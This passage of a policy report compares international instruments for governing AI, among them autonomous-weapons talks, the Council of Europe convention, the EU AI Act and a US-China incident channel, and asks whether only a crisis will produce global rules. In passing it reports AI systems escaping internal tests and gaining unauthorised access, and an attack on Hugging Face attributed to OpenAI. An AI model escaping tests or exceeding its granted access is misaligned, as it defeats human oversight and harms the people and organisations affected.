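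States can also negotiate outside the convention. After its members failed to agree on a ban on anti-personnel mines, Canada hosted the 1997 conference where a separate treaty was opened for signature. Norway began a similar process for cluster munitions in 2007. A large majority of states joined the mine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties. Five European members, including Finland and Poland, decided in 2025 to leave the mine treaty because they feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way would probably restrain many armies, but not those that have invested most in the technology.

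### What the November 2026 conference decided

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the Review Conference open formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 states wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua counts Ukraine among the states that supported a protocol or would have accepted one, even though the Ukrainian army relies on drones with autonomous functions.

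The talks ended on 21 November. The parties gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The group had previously worked only on possible elements of an instrument, so the new mandate goes slightly further. But the same consensus rule will apply to the result in 2028.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement", but acknowledged that the Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The Red Cross said it regretted a missed opportunity. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom, a diplomat from a country that wants new law told reporters the outcome was disappointing but could have been much worse. Some observers and former officers want states to prepare for talks outside the convention.

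So far, the process binds nobody and has no trigger, inspectors or penalties. A future protocol might also lack inspectors, since the convention has no standing inspectorate for its existing protocols.

### Voluntary declarations on military AI

Other governments have tried declarations, which each state can sign or decline, so no state can block the rest. The United States and China joined about 60 countries in endorsing a call for responsible military use of AI at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. Israel attended but did not endorse it, and the organisers had not invited Russia. At the next summit, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries supported a more detailed text, but China declined to endorse it. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

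More than 50 states have backed a separate American declaration from 2023. Under it, armed forces should test their AI systems, train the people who use them and keep senior officials responsible for the most consequential uses. As with the summit texts, nobody checks whether signatories comply. A government can also abandon the effort without penalty by declining to sign the next text, as the United States did.

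### The Council of Europe's convention

The first binding treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. The Council opened its framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the EU, Britain and the United States signed that day. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council members, and a year later it did not have them.

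The convention requires parties to make sure that AI used by public authorities, or by companies acting for them, respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must also address the risks from other private companies, but each may either apply the convention's rules to them or take other suitable measures. If A joined, it could satisfy the convention with fairly light rules for the firm in the hospital example.

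The treaty does not cover matters of national defence. A party may also decline to apply it to activities that protect national security, though those activities must still respect international law. The defence exemption would cover the AI systems that reportedly chose targets in Gaza, and the national security exemption would cover a great deal of surveillance.

Each party must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and regularly after that. The conference can discuss a failure and make recommendations, but it can't fine anyone. C might not be able to join, because once the treaty is in force, most states outside the Council that didn't help negotiate it need an invitation that every existing party agrees to.

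### The UN panel and Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who summarise the evidence but may not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to every state, beginning in Geneva in July 2026. Neither body's mandate covers military AI.

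The agreement did not last. In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's members, with the United States and Paraguay against. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the panel still published its first thematic brief, on safety and the loss of human control, on 21 September. According to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, the brief warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling".

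Neither body can respond to a dangerous deployment. The panel has no power to demand a company's records, and the Dialogue produces summaries of discussion. Governments designed them this way. Chesterman, who worked on the UN report that preceded them, recalls that in 2024 states did not want an ambitious institution and had no money for one.

### The call from 22 leaders

On the day the panel published its brief, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a statement by heads of government and ministers. The text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and some reports mistakenly counted 22 countries. The other countries include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore,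 South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

The statement makes three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
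- UN members should explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The first request is for companies to include "mandatory" testing, but it doesn't specify who would require it. The third comes closest to a comprehensive commitment because a threshold would apply to any developer, but it leaves the threshold undefined and is only for states to explore the idea. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement creates neither an agency nor a duty to test.

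Stubb would personally prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). The organisers left the body's form open and avoided asking for a slowdown, because they hope the United States and China will sign later. But the next day Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

The second request would help C most, and signatories can fulfil it without either superpower. Their laboratories could examine the attack on C's hospitals, and their agencies could share what they have learned from similar attacks. But the signatories would also want company records, and few of those companies are in their countries.

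### The EU's AI Act

The EU's act is comprehensive within one market, and it is the only one of these instruments with large penalties. It binds companies that offer AI in the EU, wherever they are based. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risks. Its developer must assess and reduce those risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

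These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million, much more than California's claim against OpenAI. By early December 2026 the Commission had used these powers to question developers and was reportedly preparing its first proceedings, but it had not fined any developer under them.

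The act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs it. The exemption ends if someone also uses the system for civilian purposes. Research and testing before a product reaches the market are largely exempt too, so lawyers dispute whether the act covers an agent that escapes from an internal test.

Its definition of systemic risk also covers only risks that have a significant impact on the EU's market. If C is outside the EU, attacks on its hospitals would not meet that test by themselves. C would benefit if European rules made the firm build a safer model for everyone, as ChatGPT users elsewhere benefited from Italy's order, but C couldn't require the firm to do so.

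### The United States and China

The US-China arrangement has only two members, but they are home to nearly all the leading developers. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which differ in wording. The White House called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and promised the next exchange "by November", while China promised it "in November".

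The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on armies. Volny's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation at once. If approving the whole operation were enough, an army could keep the promise while its software chose thousands of targets.

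In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more operations but is much less precise.

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the dialogue itself was due on 27 November, but it is unconfirmed whether it took place. The presidents' meeting could count as an exchange "by November", in the White House's wording, but both sides had been preparing a separate meeting of officials.

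The incident channel also lacked basic details. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither side had publicly said who would staff it or what would follow an alert. A Chinese plan for the November talks would have addressed some of these gaps. In *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, described three topics: grading risks, deciding which incidents to report and how quickly, and bringing more countries into the discussion. It also called for consequences for a government that failed to report.

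Governments can only warn each other about AI incidents they know about. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo points out that both countries would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. OpenAI waited 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, so a hotline between two governments might have carried no warning of it for most of that time.

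Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the United States and China to focus on incidents such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. If the hospital were in either country, an early warning could save lives and keep the governments from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack. The channel includes no promise to third countries, so if A and B were the United States and China, C would not be covered. Chan also thinks a treaty like those for arms control is very unlikely for the foreseeable future (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

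### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Trigger | Checks | Cost of a breach | Main exemption or gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks on autonomous weapons | Nobody yet | None yet | None yet | None yet | Anything a single party refuses |
| Declarations on military AI | Nobody | None | None | Criticism at most | States that don't sign |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify, once it is in force | Risks to rights, democracy and the rule of law | Reports to other parties | Criticism and recommendations | Defence, and national security if a party chooses |
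| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Nobody | A yearly timetable | None | None | Military AI |
| The leaders' call | Nobody | Thresholds still to be defined | Proposed for a future body | None | No duty to act |
| EU AI Act | Companies in the EU market | A breach of the act | Documents, incident reports and model evaluations | Large fines or loss of the market | Military, defence and national security |
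| US-China channel | Two governments, politically | A serious incident, undefined | None announced | None announced | Harm to other countries |

The instruments with the most members carry the mildest consequences for members that ignore them, which is consistent with Barrett's model of treaties. The sample is too small and varied to test his theory, though. The EU also had the advantage of a court, a regulator and decades of product law before it turned to AI, so its members didn't have to agree on a rule and how to enforce it at the same time.

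Military AI is the largest gap. The legally binding instruments exclude it, so only non-binding ones address it. This is partly deliberate, since exempting their armies made governments more willing to accept the civilian rules. As a result, customers in a rich market are the best protected, while people under bombardment have only the ordinary laws of war.

### Whether only a crisis will produce global rules

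One explanation for the slow progress is that governments don't yet feel enough pressure. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the British research institute Chatham House, argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when governments can no longer overlook the consequences of doing nothing. Chesterman agrees that major institutions usually follow disasters, as the League of Nations followed the First World War and the United Nations followed the Second. Climate change, which does its damage slowly, has not forced the same kind of action, even though scientists broadly agree on it.

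History supports part of this, but agreements have often come long after the disasters that prompted them. The Geneva Protocol followed the first large gas attacks by ten years, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect only in 1997. After Hiroshima, an American plan for international control of atomic energy failed within about a year, and the International Atomic Energy Agency opened only in 1957. These examples also leave out disasters that produced little. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It helped persuade the US Congress to make American plants disclose their hazardous chemicals, but few states have ratified the international convention on major industrial accidents that followed in 1993.

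Bhopal suggests it matters where a crisis happens. If AI-assisted attacks killed hundreds of patients in C, richer countries might strengthen their own hospitals and do nothing more. A crisis would probably produce global rules only if it frightened the governments whose consent those rules need, above all the United States and China.

The attack on Hugging Face was a small test of the crisis argument. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, the leaders' call appeared two months later and mentioned systems gaining unauthorised access, and the US-China channel followed the same week. Governments moved faster than before, but none accepted a new binding duty, and by November the United States was again opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons. Supporters of the argument could reply that the attack was too mild, since it killed nobody. But if every crisis without a treaty counts as too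 mild, no event could disprove the argument. It would be more useful for them to name in advance the kind of harm they think would be sufficient.

Waiting for a disaster is also a poor plan, even if the prediction is right. Nobody can withdraw a published model after it causes a disaster, and frightened governments might strike a rival's data centres before agreeing on any rules.

### Whether weak commitments prepare for one

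The other explanation is that the weak instruments are preparation. On this view, states accept mild promises first, and the meetings, definitions and experts that come with them are ready when there is demand for stronger rules.

The best precedent is Chernobyl. The Soviet reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later, before Moscow had told its neighbours anything. By 26 September governments had adopted a convention requiring states to notify others of nuclear accidents that might affect them. The accident created the political will, and governments could work that quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and had published voluntary guidelines the year before, from which they took much of the text. Even then, they kept notification voluntary for accidents with nuclear weapons.

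The ozone treaty had a similar start. In 1985 states signed a framework convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on any chemical. It gave them a forum for negotiating the Montreal Protocol, which they adopted two years later.

Weak commitments can also fail to produce results. The framework convention on climate change dates from 1992, and global emissions are far higher today. On AI, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* reported in May 2024 a voluntary commitment to develop shared thresholds for severe risks through new national safety institutes. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no such thresholds. Chesterman writes that Britain and the United States renamed their institutes and that many attendees found the Paris meeting closer to a trade show. A government can also cite a weak commitment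 as a reason to delay a stronger one, as opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons can now do until 2028.

The two explanations are compatible, and the Chernobyl case fits both. It is therefore useful to ask what any weak instrument would provide on the first day of a crisis. The EU's AI Act would provide the most, because the Commission could immediately demand documents and order a model off the EU market. The expert group on autonomous weapons could provide draft language, and the UN panel could provide scientists whom many governments had accepted. The US-China channel could be as valuable as the agreement after Chernobyl, but only if the two governments decide who answers a call and what their companies must tell them first. The leaders' call has not yet created any staff or procedures, but it identified 20 governments that might fund some.
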